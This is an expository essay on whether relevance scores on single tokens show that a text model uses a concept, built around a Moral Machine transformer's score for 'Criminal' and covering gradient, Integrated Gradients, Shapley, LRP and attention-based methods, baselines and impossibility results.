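# Relevance scores on single words as evidence that a model uses a concept

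## From a highlighted word to a claimed reason: the steps of the inference

A neural network for text computes its output through thousands to billions of arithmetic operations, and nobody can read the reason for an output directly off those operations. Attribution methods are one common response. They take a model, an input and an output, and compute a number for each piece of the input that is meant to express how much that piece contributed to the output. Software usually displays these numbers as colours over the text, so a reader can see, for example, that "terrible" weighed heavily in the verdict on a film review. The term "relevance score" covers the literature's various names for this number, including attribution, saliency and importance.

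The pieces are tokens, the units of text that a model reads, usually words or parts of words. The target is the output quantity that the relevance scores explain, such as the model's score for one answer or the difference between its scores for two answers. The analyst needs to state the target each time. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that in a model that writes text, relevance scores have no fixed meaning until the analyst has specified the target, what stays fixed, and which tokens can receive a score. Nguyen's example is a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If the French words the model has already written can receive a score, much of the relevance for "noir" goes to them, because they make an adjective likely. If only words in the English prompt can receive a score, the relevance goes to "black".

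Label words are tokens that name a category, such as "Criminal" or "Evaluation". A large score on a label word does not show that the model based its decision on the category, for example that it held criminality against somebody. That conclusion is about the named concept, which is different from the word. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines input attribution as a measure of how much the output would change if a token were absent, and concept attribution as a division of the output among concepts inside the model. A concept has two parts: something the model computes with, which an experimenter can alter to change the output, and a description that a person can understand. A large score on the word "Criminal" establishes neither part. The analyst supplies the description and still has to find something inside the model that matches it.

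### Three men against three criminals

*Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, a small study by Goel, Das and Chopra (February 2026), contains an unusually clear example of the inference. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict how people answer dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online game in which a self-driving car cannot avoid an accident and the player picks the outcome. For *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) collected almost 40 million such choices from over 2.3 million people.

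The model is tiny, with 104,000 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It takes each side of a dilemma as a list of 23 tokens, one per character type, rather than as sentences. Each token encodes its character type, the number of characters of that type on that side, and which side it is. A side without doctors still has doctor tokens, with a count of zero. A summary token gathers information from the 46 tokens of both sides through two layers of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer passes information between tokens. The model turns the result into a single number, its preference for saving one side over the other.

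"Character type" is a slightly loose description, because the tokens that Goel and colleagues mention include CrossingSignal and Intervention. Awad and colleagues list only 20 characters, from Man and Woman to Dog and Cat. The column list in *Data and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models* confirms that the other two are fields in the Moral Machine data that describe the scene. CrossingSignal is the traffic light for pedestrians, and Intervention is whether the car stays on course or swerves. So each side presumably has 20 tokens for characters and three for circumstances.

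The model matched the human answer in 77.1% of the 1.7 million scenarios that Goel and colleagues held out of training. Larger versions reached at most 77.5%, and the researchers kept the smaller one because it is easier to analyse. Its accuracy is respectable for such a small model, but doesn't show how it gets its answers.

To explain single decisions, the authors adapted a method that Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, had developed for transformers. It works back from the output through the attention layers to the tokens and discards negative contributions on the way. Goel and colleagues then rescaled the 46 scores so that they add up to 1. For a dilemma with three men on one side and three criminals on the other, they concluded that the "Criminal" token was the main driver of the decision. These are the scores they give:

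| Token | How many in this dilemma | Relevance score | Multiple of an equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | 3 | 0.27 | 12.4 |
| CrossingSignal | (circumstance) | 0.04 | 1.8 |
| Intervention | (circumstance) | 0.04 | 1.8 |
| FemaleDoctor | 0 | 0.03 | 1.4 |
| MaleDoctor | 0 | 0.03 | 1.4 |
| Man, on the side with the men | 3 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Man, on the side with the criminals | 0 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

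If all 46 tokens had equal scores, each would have 1/46, or about 0.022. "Criminal" has more than twelve times that, which is a high concentration but not most of the total. The seven scores in the table add up to 0.43, so more than half of the total lies on the other 39 tokens, whose scores the paper does not list.

The bottom rows are odd. There are no doctors in this dilemma, yet each doctor token scores three times as high as the token for the three men who are present. The Man token also has the same score, to two decimals, on the side with three men as on the side with none. The model could be using the information that there are no doctors. Tokens also exchange information in the attention layers, so a score at the doctors' position may partly reflect other tokens. Or the method may give scores of about this size to tokens that have no effect. The study contains no test that would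 distinguish these explanations. If the last one is right, 0.03 is roughly the noise level, and the score for "Criminal" is still well above it.

Goel and colleagues also measured the influence of the characters in a second way, which I think is more informative than the first.

[Correction: the sentence above is garbled and should read: "Goel and colleagues also measured the influence of the characters in a second way, which is the more informative of the two."]

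They generated 20,000 artificial dilemmas, recorded the model's preference in each, and used linear regression to estimate how that preference shifts when a given character is on a side, holding the number of individuals on both sides constant. The average effect of Criminal was -0.10, meaning that a criminal on a side lowers the model's probability of favouring that side by about ten percentage points. The effect was +0.12 for Pregnant, +0.11 for Stroller, +0.09 for Girl and +0.08 for Boy, and near zero for Man and Woman. The top four are also the four characters that Awad and colleagues found people spare most. Because group size is constant, a criminal replaces another character, so the -0.10 compares a criminal with the usual mix of other characters.

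This adds a direction, which the relevance score lacks. The method discards negative contributions, so the score cannot fall below zero, and 0.27 alone does not show which side the word helped. Goel and colleagues describe the score as a share of the "positive evidence favoring Team 1". Their notation suggests that Team 1 is the criminals' side, in which case the label would have helped to save the criminals, contrary to the average effect. They do not report which side the model chose. The label probably counted against the criminals, but the support for that comes from the regression, which gives an average over many dilemmas and cannot show what happened in this one.

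### The four steps

The step from "this token has the largest score" to "the model decided on the ground of criminality" seems small, partly because of how people read highlighted text. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences with coloured words and asked how important a given word was to the model. The colours, which the researchers had assigned at random, gave the answer, but irrelevant features such as word length still shifted the ratings. Schuff and colleagues suggest that readers assume the model reasons like a human and fill any gaps with what they find plausible. A label word makes this especially easy because it already looks like the name of a reason.

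Written out, the inference makes four claims:

1. The word influenced the output.
2. Its meaning did so, and not its place or form.
3. The model uses the named concept in its reasoning.
4. This holds beyond the one case.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* why evidence for one such claim does not establish the next. They distinguish claims about observed associations, about the effects of deliberate changes, and about what would have happened in a particular case, and hold that each kind needs stronger evidence than the one before. They also treat naming a concept as a separate claim, a "semantic assignment". A description may accurately predict when an internal feature becomes active without showing what the feature does.

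**Influence** can be missing even where the score is large, for instance because other words carry the same information. The control is ablation, which means removing or masking the word and measuring the change in the output. Researchers call scores faithful when they correctly predict such changes. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) defines influence this way, comparing a model's answer with several answers it gives without a piece of information. The paper acknowledges that this definition assigns no influence to information that merely reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway. In the dilemma with the three criminals, setting their count to zero leaves three men against nobody, and the model might react to the numbers. Replacing the criminals with three women would keep the groups equal in size. Goel and colleagues report neither test for this dilemma.

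Even if a token has influence, its **meaning** may not be the reason. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, gave two language models accounts of ethical conflicts, with and without a suggestion that the author was in the wrong. They trained a small module to edit the models' internal activations to imitate the effect of adding or removing the suggestion, and scored the edit at each token. In the model Gemma, 29.5% of all four-space indents landed among the top 5% of scores, the same rate as for the word "wrong". The scores agreed moderately with the effects of cancelling individual edits (a median rank correlation of 0.58), so the high scores were not just noise. But an indent has no meaning that could bear on the ethics, so its position apparently carried information from elsewhere in the text. The same could happen at the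 word "Criminal", where a high score would not seem strange to readers.

The controls are to replace the word with a synonym, an opposite or a word that should not matter, and to swap the two sides. Position is a known concern in the Moral Machine model. Goel and colleagues found that its raw answers were not symmetric, and they average over both orders to correct this. The everyday meaning of "Criminal" plays little part, because the model receives the word as a row of 32 learned numbers rather than as letters, and those numbers would work identically under another name.

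**Use of the concept** does not follow even if the token's content affected the output. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) illustrates the problem with bird photographs. Heatmaps tend to mark the head or upper body whatever the species, and a viewer can only guess whether colour, texture or shape mattered. A highlighted word makes it easier to guess a reason, but the guess is no more reliable. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (Qu, Guo and Wang, 2025) examines a classifier for which "Chicago" was a sign of a fake hotel review. All eight participants in the paper's lab study were confused when they saw only highlighted words, and many of the reasons they came up with were wrong. The paper's explanation is that fake reviewers often repeat a hotel's full name, including the city. Inferring from a high score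 on "Criminal" that a model uses the concept of criminality is the same kind of step as inferring that this classifier treats Chicago as a dishonest place, although it sounds more plausible.

Goel and colleagues draw this inference. They call the contrast between criminals and other characters "legality" bias and place it in the first layer because attention weights there correlate with the model's preferences. A learned penalty on one token would produce the same pattern even if the model had no concept of law. They also switched off 45 of 256 neurons in the second layer, which lowered agreement with a ranking of all the characters from 92.1% to 90.8%. This is an intervention, but it tests the whole ranking rather than criminality. The difference between a token penalty and a concept of law matters in practice because they propose to reduce the bias by clamping particular attention weights.

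The control here is to test the concept separately from its word. The Moral Machine allows this because some of its pedestrians break the law by crossing on red. If altering one internal variable changed how the model treated both criminals and jaywalkers, but not other characters, calling that variable "legality" would be much better justified.

**Generality** fails when a word works only in the setting where the analyst found it. Qu and colleagues' classifier scored 0.88 on Chicago hotels, measured by F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms (1 is best). A classifier trained on the same Chicago words scored 0.70 on hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles, where the names of those cities were among the strongest signs of a fake. The control is to repeat the test on many inputs, including some from another source. The 0.27 comes from one dilemma. The 20,000 artificial dilemmas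 give much broader support for the influence of the "Criminal" token, but only within this model and its fixed list of types. A language model that reads the same dilemma as prose would need its own tests.

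## How relevance scores are computed, and what each choice changes

The score of 0.27 for "Criminal" in the Moral Machine model comes from one method, with settings that Goel and colleagues chose. A different method or different settings would have given a different score, and perhaps a different top word.

In the formulas below, x is the input and f(x) is the target that the model computes from it. Attribution methods differ in ways that change how to read their scores. A score may have a sign, which shows whether a word counts for or against the output, or only a size. The scores may or may not add up to a definite quantity. Most methods also need something to stand in for a missing word, and their users do not always state what they used. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of 105 works, that no method is free of such assumptions and that a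 score has meaning only relative to them.

One property needs a definition in advance. Scores are complete if they add up to the difference between the output for the real input x and the output for a baseline x′, the reference input that represents absence:

sum of all scores = f(x) − f(x′)

Completeness fixes the total, much as a restaurant bill does, and leaves open how to divide it.

### Gradients

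The gradient measures how fast the output changes when one number in the input changes slightly. A transformer receives each token as a row of numbers (64 in the Moral Machine model), so each token has one rate of change per number, and the analyst has to condense these into one score.

The gradient norm is the length of that row, which is the square root of the sum of the squared rates. It has no sign, and the scores of the words in a sentence don't add up to a meaningful total. It measures the effect of slightly changing a word's numbers rather than removing the word, and the changed numbers usually match no word.

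Gradient times input multiplies each number by its rate of change, written ∂f/∂x, and adds up the products for the token:

score of token i = Σ xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

The gradient-times-input score does have a sign. It in effect compares the token with a row of zeros, assuming that the rate of change stays constant down to zero. The scores are complete in a linear model, where this assumption holds, but generally not in other models. Sarpong and Commey use the function f = x₁ × x₂ as a running example, with both inputs equal to 1. It could represent two words that affect the output only when both are present. The output changes at a rate of 1 with respect to each input, so each input gets a score of 1, and the scores total 2 although the output is only 1.

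Gradients can also miss a word that matters a great deal. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises steeply and then flattens. Going from x = 0 to x = 1 raises the output by 0.993, nearly its whole range. But the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, so both gradient methods give the feature a score of 0.034. Similarly, when a model is already certain of its answer, a small change to the decisive word may barely affect the output.

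### Integrated Gradients and Shapley values

Integrated Gradients deals with the flat part of the curve by measuring the slope along the whole way from the baseline to the input:

score of part i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The integral is the average slope along the straight line from x′ to x, which software typically estimates using 20 to 300 points. Multiplying this average by the distance part i moves gives part i's contribution. For the flattening curve, this gives the correct result, 0.993. The scores are signed. They are also complete for any baseline, because the small changes along the line add up to the total change.

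The baseline here stands in for the absent word, and the analyst has to choose it. For text it is often a row of zeros, but it can be a neutral word or a paraphrase of the whole sentence. With f = x₁ × x₂ and a baseline of zero for both parts, each part gets ½. If the baseline is 1 for the first part and 0 for the second, the first part gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second differs from its baseline. The analyst can also average over many baselines, and Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) define the method in this more general form in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. With text, the points on the line between the baseline and the input are not words. The model was not trained on such inputs, so it is unclear how its slopes there relate to the way it handles real sentences.

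Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Imagine adding the words to an empty input one at a time, in random order, and noting how much the output changes as each arrives. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. In symbols, with d words and v(S) for the output when only the words in the set S are present:

score of word i = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

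The sum runs over every set S that leaves out word i, and the factor with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i. The scores can be positive or negative, and they add up to the output with all words minus the output with none. For f = x₁ × x₂ and a zero baseline, they are again ½ and ½, because each word comes last in half the orders and then raises the output from 0 to 1.

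The formula does not specify v(S), so the analyst must decide what it means for a word to be absent. The analyst can replace the missing words with a fixed reference, draw replacements from a collection of other inputs, or average over the words that would plausibly appear there given the remaining ones. These options give the same answer only when the features are independent, which words in a sentence are not. Specialists disagree about which option is right. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend replacing features without regard to the rest, because the alternative does not separate what the model uses from what is merely correlated with it. Aas, Jullum and Løland object that this tests the model on combinations that never occur. Both objections seem fair. If "murderer" and "prison" usually appear together, using plausible replacements can give credit to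 a word the model ignores, while replacing words without regard to the rest produces sentences nobody would write.

The other obstacle is the amount of computation. An exact calculation needs the model's output for every subset of the words. For the 46 tokens of the Moral Machine model, that means about 70 trillion subsets for a single dilemma. KernelSHAP, a common approximation, samples some of the subsets and fits a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs for them.

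### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, works backwards from the output. It starts with f(x) as the relevance of the output unit and divides each unit's relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. For a unit j with inputs xᵢ and connection weights wᵢⱼ, the rule is:

relevance of i = Σⱼ (xᵢ × wᵢⱼ) / (zⱼ + ε) × relevance of j

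Here zⱼ is the total that unit j received, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by a number close to zero. Suppose two inputs contributed 3 and −2.99 to a unit with a relevance of 1. The total is 0.01, so without ε their scores would be 300 and −299, which add up to 1 but are individually far too large to be meaningful.

LRP scores can be positive or negative, and in principle they are conserved. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the contributions in every layer as adding up to the output. That total is f(x) itself, not its difference from a baseline the analyst picked. LRP does not specify an input to represent a word's absence. Its implicit reference is a value of zero inside the network, and in a network of simple threshold units without constant terms, it gives the same scores as gradient times input.

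Transformers contain operations that the basic rule does not fit, and early versions for transformers skipped part of the network when passing relevance back. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) derives rules for the missing operations, including multiplication. Attention multiplies a weight (how strongly one token draws on another) by the content of the token it draws on. The multiplication rule gives each factor half the relevance, so x₁ × x₂ again yields ½ and ½. A token's score therefore partly reflects its role in directing attention, as well as the content it supplied.

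Another operation, the softmax, turns raw attention scores into weights that add up to 1. It outputs equal weights even if all its inputs are zero, so part of its output comes from no particular input. Achtibat and colleagues assign that part to a constant term, which means the token scores need not add up exactly to the output. Spreading it evenly over the inputs would preserve the total, but would give each input a share of relevance that did not come from it. Software can compute LRP in a single backward pass, and *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes it as the input multiplied by a modified gradient.

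### Gradient-weighted attention

Goel and colleagues used a method from a different family, which looks only at the attention layers. A transformer layer has several attention heads, which run in parallel, and each head has a table A of weights from every token to every other. The method multiplies each weight by its gradient, sets negative products to zero, and averages over the heads:

Ā = I + average over heads of max(0, A × ∂f/∂A)

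The identity matrix I stands for the information a token keeps about itself from layer to layer. Multiplying the tables Ā of all layers gives one table, and its row for the summary token contains the relevance scores.

In their original method, Chefer and colleagues multiplied the gradient by a relevance from LRP. The version with raw attention weights comes from a later paper, *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021). Goel and colleagues cite the original method, but their formula uses the raw weights. The 0.27 was therefore computed without LRP, and the network's other layers enter the calculation only through the gradient.

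The method sets negative products to zero because methods that ignore sign when multiplying attention weights can add up contributions that should have cancelled. But the clipping happens before the averaging, so a negative contribution through one head can't offset a positive one through another. If a token pushes the output up by 0.3 through one of two heads and down by 0.3 through the other, its net effect is zero but its score is 0.15. This may be one reason why the doctors who were not in the dilemma still scored 0.03 each.

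Gradient-weighted attention produces scores that have no sign and do not sum to a meaningful total, and it does not define what it means for a word to be absent. It still seems to rank words well. Achtibat and colleagues, who were proposing a rival method, AttnLRP, tested rankings by replacing high-scoring and low-scoring tokens and comparing the effects. On next-word prediction with the language model LLaMA 2, gradient-weighted attention reached 9.79, close to AttnLRP's 10.93 and far above Integrated Gradients (4.05) and gradient times input (0.18). A random ranking scored −0.07.

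### One decision under several baselines

A model small enough to work out by hand shows how much relevance scores depend on the baseline. The model scores sparing group B over group A as w(B) − w(A), where w is 1 for a man and 0.2 for a criminal. If A is a man and B is a criminal, the output is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, so the model spares the man.

Each of the two words contributes its own term, and the terms do not interact. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values therefore give each word the same score, which is its term for the real input minus its term for the baseline. Everything in the following table comes from the choice of baseline.

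| Baseline | Score of "Man" | Score of "Criminal" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody on either side (zero) | −1.0 | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| A man on both sides | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| A criminal on both sides | −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Average of the last two | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |

With the zero baseline, "Man" contributes most to the decision, and "Criminal" even counts slightly in the criminal's favour, because this model assigns a criminal more value than nobody. "Criminal" receives all the relevance when the baseline has a man on both sides, and none when it has a criminal on both sides. The model and the input are the same in all four rows, and all four are correct.

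From the second row alone, a reader would conclude that the model penalises criminals, and from the third alone, that it favours men. For this model, both conclusions describe the same fact, the gap of 0.8 between the weights. Saying that the model penalised someone for being a criminal means comparing that person with a similar person who is not a criminal. The second row makes that comparison, but the zero baseline, which is the default in much software, does not.

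The Moral Machine model represents an absent character's count of zero with numbers it learned in training, and it has never received a row of zeros as input. Integrated Gradients with the usual zero baseline would therefore compare the three criminals with a meaningless token instead of an empty space. Gradient-weighted attention avoids this problem only because it makes no stated comparison, so it is unclear what the 0.27 is relative to.

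### Target, sign, scale and omitted tokens

The hand-worked model also shows what happens to the scores after the main calculation. Gradient times input and LRP both give −1.0 for "Man" and +0.2 for "Criminal", the same as the zero baseline. The gradients with respect to the two weights are −1 and +1, so by gradient norm the words are tied. Authors then often process the scores further:

| Treatment of −1.0 and +0.2 | "Man" | "Criminal" |
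|---|---|---|
| Absolute values, rescaled to a sum of 1 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Negative scores set to zero, then rescaled | 0 | 1.00 |
| The same, with "sparing A over B" as the target | 1.00 | 0 |

In the middle row, "Criminal" has all of the positive evidence, even though the decision went against the criminal. The score accurately describes what favoured side B, but a reader who took it for the reason behind the decision would be badly misled. Changing the target from sparing B to sparing A reverses every sign, and clipping then removes "Criminal" instead of the other word.

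This may help explain why Goel and colleagues count the 0.27 as evidence for what seems to be the criminals' side. Their target is the model's raw preference for whichever group is in second place. To even out the effect of order, they computed scores for the dilemma with the groups in each order and averaged them. When the groups are swapped, the men are in second place, so the same target measures the preference for the men. Goel and colleagues do not mention reversing its sign for that order. If they did not, the average mixes evidence for the criminals with evidence for the men, and a large share of the 0.27 may come from the label counting against the criminals. In the hand-worked model, the same procedure gives each word a score of 0.5, so the scores no longer show which group each word favors.

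Language models offer a wider choice of targets. A model that picks between answers "A" and "B" has a raw score, or logit, for each. Suppose a word in the prompt raises both logits by 2, perhaps because it makes a single letter a likely reply. The word gets a relevance score of 2 if the target is the logit of "B", but zero if the target is the difference between the two logits, which determines the model's choice. Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, use the logit of the word the model produced, which suits their question of whether a model draws on an image or on the accompanying text. They also add up relevance separately for all image tokens and all text tokens. Whether to score single tokens or groups is another choice, and positive and negative scores within a group can cancel.

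Some methods give nearly the same scores whichever output is being explained. When Chefer and colleagues applied several older methods to photographs of two objects, most of the heatmaps looked much the same for either object. Such a score marks what is conspicuous in the input but cannot explain why the model chose one answer over another.

Rescaling scores to sum to one removes information about their overall size. If both weights in the hand-worked model were a hundred times smaller, the output would be −0.008, which is nearly neutral, but every number in the last table would stay the same. A token can therefore have a share of 0.27 whether the output is strong or nearly neutral. A share also depends on how many tokens divide the total, so shares from inputs of different lengths are hard to compare.

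Leaving tokens out has a similar effect. Goel and colleagues report scores for the 46 character and circumstance tokens and, like Chefer and colleagues, drop the summary token. This is sensible for display because the summary token has no content of its own. But the identity matrix in the formula gives the summary token a raw score of at least 1, while the gradient weighting typically makes the other entries small. Rescaling afterwards makes the 46 scores add up to 100%, however small their total was before.

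Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design*, made several of these choices when they used AttnLRP to see which parts of a prompt shape the code that a language model writes. They kept only the prompt's relevance scores, excluding those for chat formatting markers and for code the model had already written. They then took absolute values, rescaled them for each word of output, and averaged the results. They found that example code in the prompt, along with the instructions attached to it, had the strongest influence. Because they dropped the signs, that influence could have made a piece of code either more or less likely. Because they left out earlier output, the finding compares parts of the prompt with each other and doesn't show how much the prompt mattered compared with what the model had just written.

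### How far methods disagree

Different methods often rank the same words differently. Krishna and colleagues, cited by Sarpong and Commey, compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

A correlation over all words could hide agreement on the top word, which is what people usually quote. Figures from Achtibat and colleagues suggest that the top word is not safe either. They used reading questions that a model had answered correctly and checked how often the highest-scoring token was part of the marked answer in the text:

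| Method | Mixtral 8x7b | Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 3% | 3% |
| Gradient times input | 56% | 60% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68% | 10% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 91% | 94% |
| AttnLRP | 96% | 94% |

On Flan-T5-XL, AttnLRP put its top score inside the answer for 94% of questions and Integrated Gradients for 10%, so the two methods gave their top scores to different tokens on at least 84% of questions. This is true even if the model relied on words outside the marked answer. Achtibat and colleagues call the assumption that it relied on the marked answer not entirely accurate. Integrated Gradients reached 68% on the other model, so a method's good record on one network is weak support for using it on another.

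Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. In the hand-worked model, a single method gave opposite rankings under two baselines, and both were right. Sarpong and Commey hold that a disagreement is informative about the model only if the methods share a baseline, a definition of absence and the other settings. They suggest checking first that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same units, then comparing baselines and definitions of absence, then measuring the error from sampling or from too few steps. They treat a difference as substantive only if it remains after these checks. The advice is sound, but it also implies that agreement is limited evidence, since two methods with the same unsuitable baseline may agree perfectly. Completeness is not a safeguard either, since Bilodeau and colleagues prove that complete scores can be no better than guessing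 for predicting how a model responds to a changed feature.

### What authors should report

Sarpong and Commey turn their survey into a checklist of ten things a study should state when it relies on relevance scores. The score for "Criminal" is a convenient test case for the checklist.

| What to state | What Goel and colleagues state for the 0.27 |
|---|---|
| 1. The model, its training and the exact output explained | Yes, except whether the target changes sign when the groups trade places |
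| 2. The units that receive scores, and any clipping, rescaling or grouping | Yes |
| 3. The baseline | None; the method has no explicit one |
| 4. What counts as absence, or how inputs were altered | No |
| 5. The path, the subsets or the sampling scheme | Not applicable; they give the formula for each layer |
| 6. Which formal properties hold, such as completeness | No |
| 7. Approximation error, random seeds and uncertainty | No sampling in the method; no uncertainty given |
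| 8. Whether scores change when the model's weights or training labels are randomised | No |
| 9. A measure of faithfulness and one of stability | No |
| 10. Known weaknesses of the method in this setting | No |

The study covers the items about procedure well, so readers can reconstruct much of what the 0.27 means. It reports little on the items about evidence. Items 8 and 9 would be easy to do with such a small model, since retraining it on shuffled answers or repeating the calculation on slightly different dilemmas needs no special equipment.

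One weakness of the checklist is that it requires authors to name their baseline but not to try a second one. A paper could state that it compared the criminal with a man, report −0.8 for "Criminal", and satisfy item 3 without telling readers that the reverse comparison moves the whole score to "Man". Authors who make a claim about which word drove a decision should report the scores under at least two defensible baselines. If the top word changes, they should include the comparison in the claim. In this example, the scores support only the weaker claim that the model preferred a man to a criminal, not that "the decision rested on criminality".

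## Whether a large score shows that the word had influence

Knowing exactly how a score was computed does not settle whether the word influenced the output, which depends on what would happen if somebody changed the word. For Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, a proof shows that the score alone cannot, in general, support a claim of influence. For other methods, the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers arranged in advance which words would matter.

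### Two models with the same score

Bilodeau and colleagues prove their result for every method that is both complete and linear. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate terms, one per feature, the method gives each feature the score it would get if its term were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values meet both conditions.

A single feature is enough to see the problem. Take an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, and compare four models:

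| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Integrated Gradients score | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3x − 2x² | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2x − 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| absolute value of 2x − 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The first two models, x and 3x − 2x², agree at the baseline and at the input, so both get a score of 1. (The slope of 3x − 2x² is 3 − 4x, which averages 1 between 0 and 1.) But increasing the input from 1 to 1.1 raises the output of x to 1.1 and lowers the output of 3x − 2x² to 0.88. An analyst who knows only the score can't tell whether more of the feature would raise or lower the output. Any other complete method would give the same score, because with one feature, completeness fixes it at f(1) − f(0).

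The other two models are identical for every input above ½, so they respond the same way to any small change around 1. Their scores are 2 and 0 because they differ at the baseline. An input can therefore score zero even when the model responds steeply to changes in it.

The general theorem is about an analyst who has the scores and wants to decide between two ways the output might respond when a feature changes slightly, such as rising or falling, or reacting or staying flat. The analyst may use any decision rule. Call the rule's sensitivity the lowest probability, over all models that respond in one way, that the rule classifies them correctly, and its specificity the same for models that respond in the other way. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

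specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the scores and guesses "rising" 70% of the time is right with probability 0.7 for rising models and 0.3 for falling ones. This reaches the limit, so no rule based on the scores can do better than guessing.

The proof relies on the baseline being far from the input. The analyst wants to know how the model behaves near the input, but a complete score also depends on the model's output at the baseline. A flexible model can combine any behaviour near the input with any output far from it, so for any local behaviour and any number, some model has that behaviour and gives the feature that number as its score.

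### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem depends on two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its present value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range the analyst is asking about. Second, the class of possible models includes functions that behave in any given way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption, but linear models don't, and the usual methods give the right answer for them.

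The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that the scores for a particular model are wrong. Sensitivity and specificity are worst cases, so a rule that works on every model but one counts as a failure. The theorem also covers only complete and linear methods. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient, which is not complete, does reveal whether an output reacts to sufficiently small changes. Gradient-weighted attention is not complete either, so the theorem does not apply to the 0.27 for "Criminal". But nobody has proved that this method shows whether the word had influence.

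The theorem does not cover the change of replacing the input with the baseline. With a single feature, a complete score exactly equals the effect of that change. This is no longer true when features interact. In the earlier example x₁ × x₂, each input scores ½ under a zero baseline, but setting either one to zero lowers the output by 1.

The written proof is for continuous features, and words are discrete, but Bilodeau and colleagues remark that the same argument works, with heavier notation, for discrete features with more than a few possible values. A language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries, so words meet this condition. Suppose a prompt has one open slot, currently filled by "Criminal", and the baseline fills it with "Man". Two models might give the same outputs for both words but completely different outputs for "Burglar". Any complete method gives "Criminal" the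 same score in both models, because the score is the difference between the outputs for "Criminal" and "Man". We therefore can't tell from the score whether a model would treat "Burglar" the same way as "Criminal".

Training may produce models whose scores are more informative than those of arbitrary functions. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves this possibility open, but they offer two kinds of evidence against relying on it. One is a calculation for a simple family of models, axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution. For suitable baselines, the score at x = 1 has the wrong sign in between 25% and 50% of these models. This is better than chance, but still a high error rate for such simple functions.

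The other is a set of tests by Bilodeau and colleagues, who trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They varied single features by up to 10% of their range and compared the networks' actual responses with those the scores suggested. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values performed about as well as guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did much better than guessing on images. These results weaken the reply, but only for the kinds of data tested. None of the datasets contained text, and changing one pixel slightly is very different from replacing a word.

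Bilodeau and colleagues recommend measuring the response directly by running the model on changed inputs. For continuous features, this can take many runs. They estimate that about 20,000 are needed to find out reliably whether a model reacts to any of ten pixels. Text often requires far fewer, since comparing one word with one chosen alternative takes two runs.

### Words planted in the training data

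To test relevance scores on text, researchers need to know which words a model relies on. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues met this need by making certain words decisive. They took real collections of film reviews and online comments, each with two possible labels, and invented two tokens, "#0" and "#1", that appear nowhere in them. They then enlarged each collection by 20% with artificial examples. Each artificial example is a real text with one of the tokens inserted at a random place, and the token alone determines the label, so a glowing review containing "#0" is labelled negative.

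Models trained on the mixed data labelled at least 99.7% of new artificial examples correctly, while models trained only on the original texts scored 50% on the same examples, which is chance. The planted token was therefore enough to get the right label, and the rest of the text didn't help. The researchers could then count how often an attribution method gave the planted token the highest score.

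They also planted pairs of tokens. In some datasets a token determined the label only if a second token was present, and in others the order of the two tokens determined it. For pairs, the measure is the share of the two highest-scoring tokens that were planted. The tests used BERT (an early transformer) and an LSTM (an older type of network that processes text word by word). The table gives the range of results over three datasets.

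| Method | BERT, one planted token | BERT, two | LSTM, one | LSTM, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
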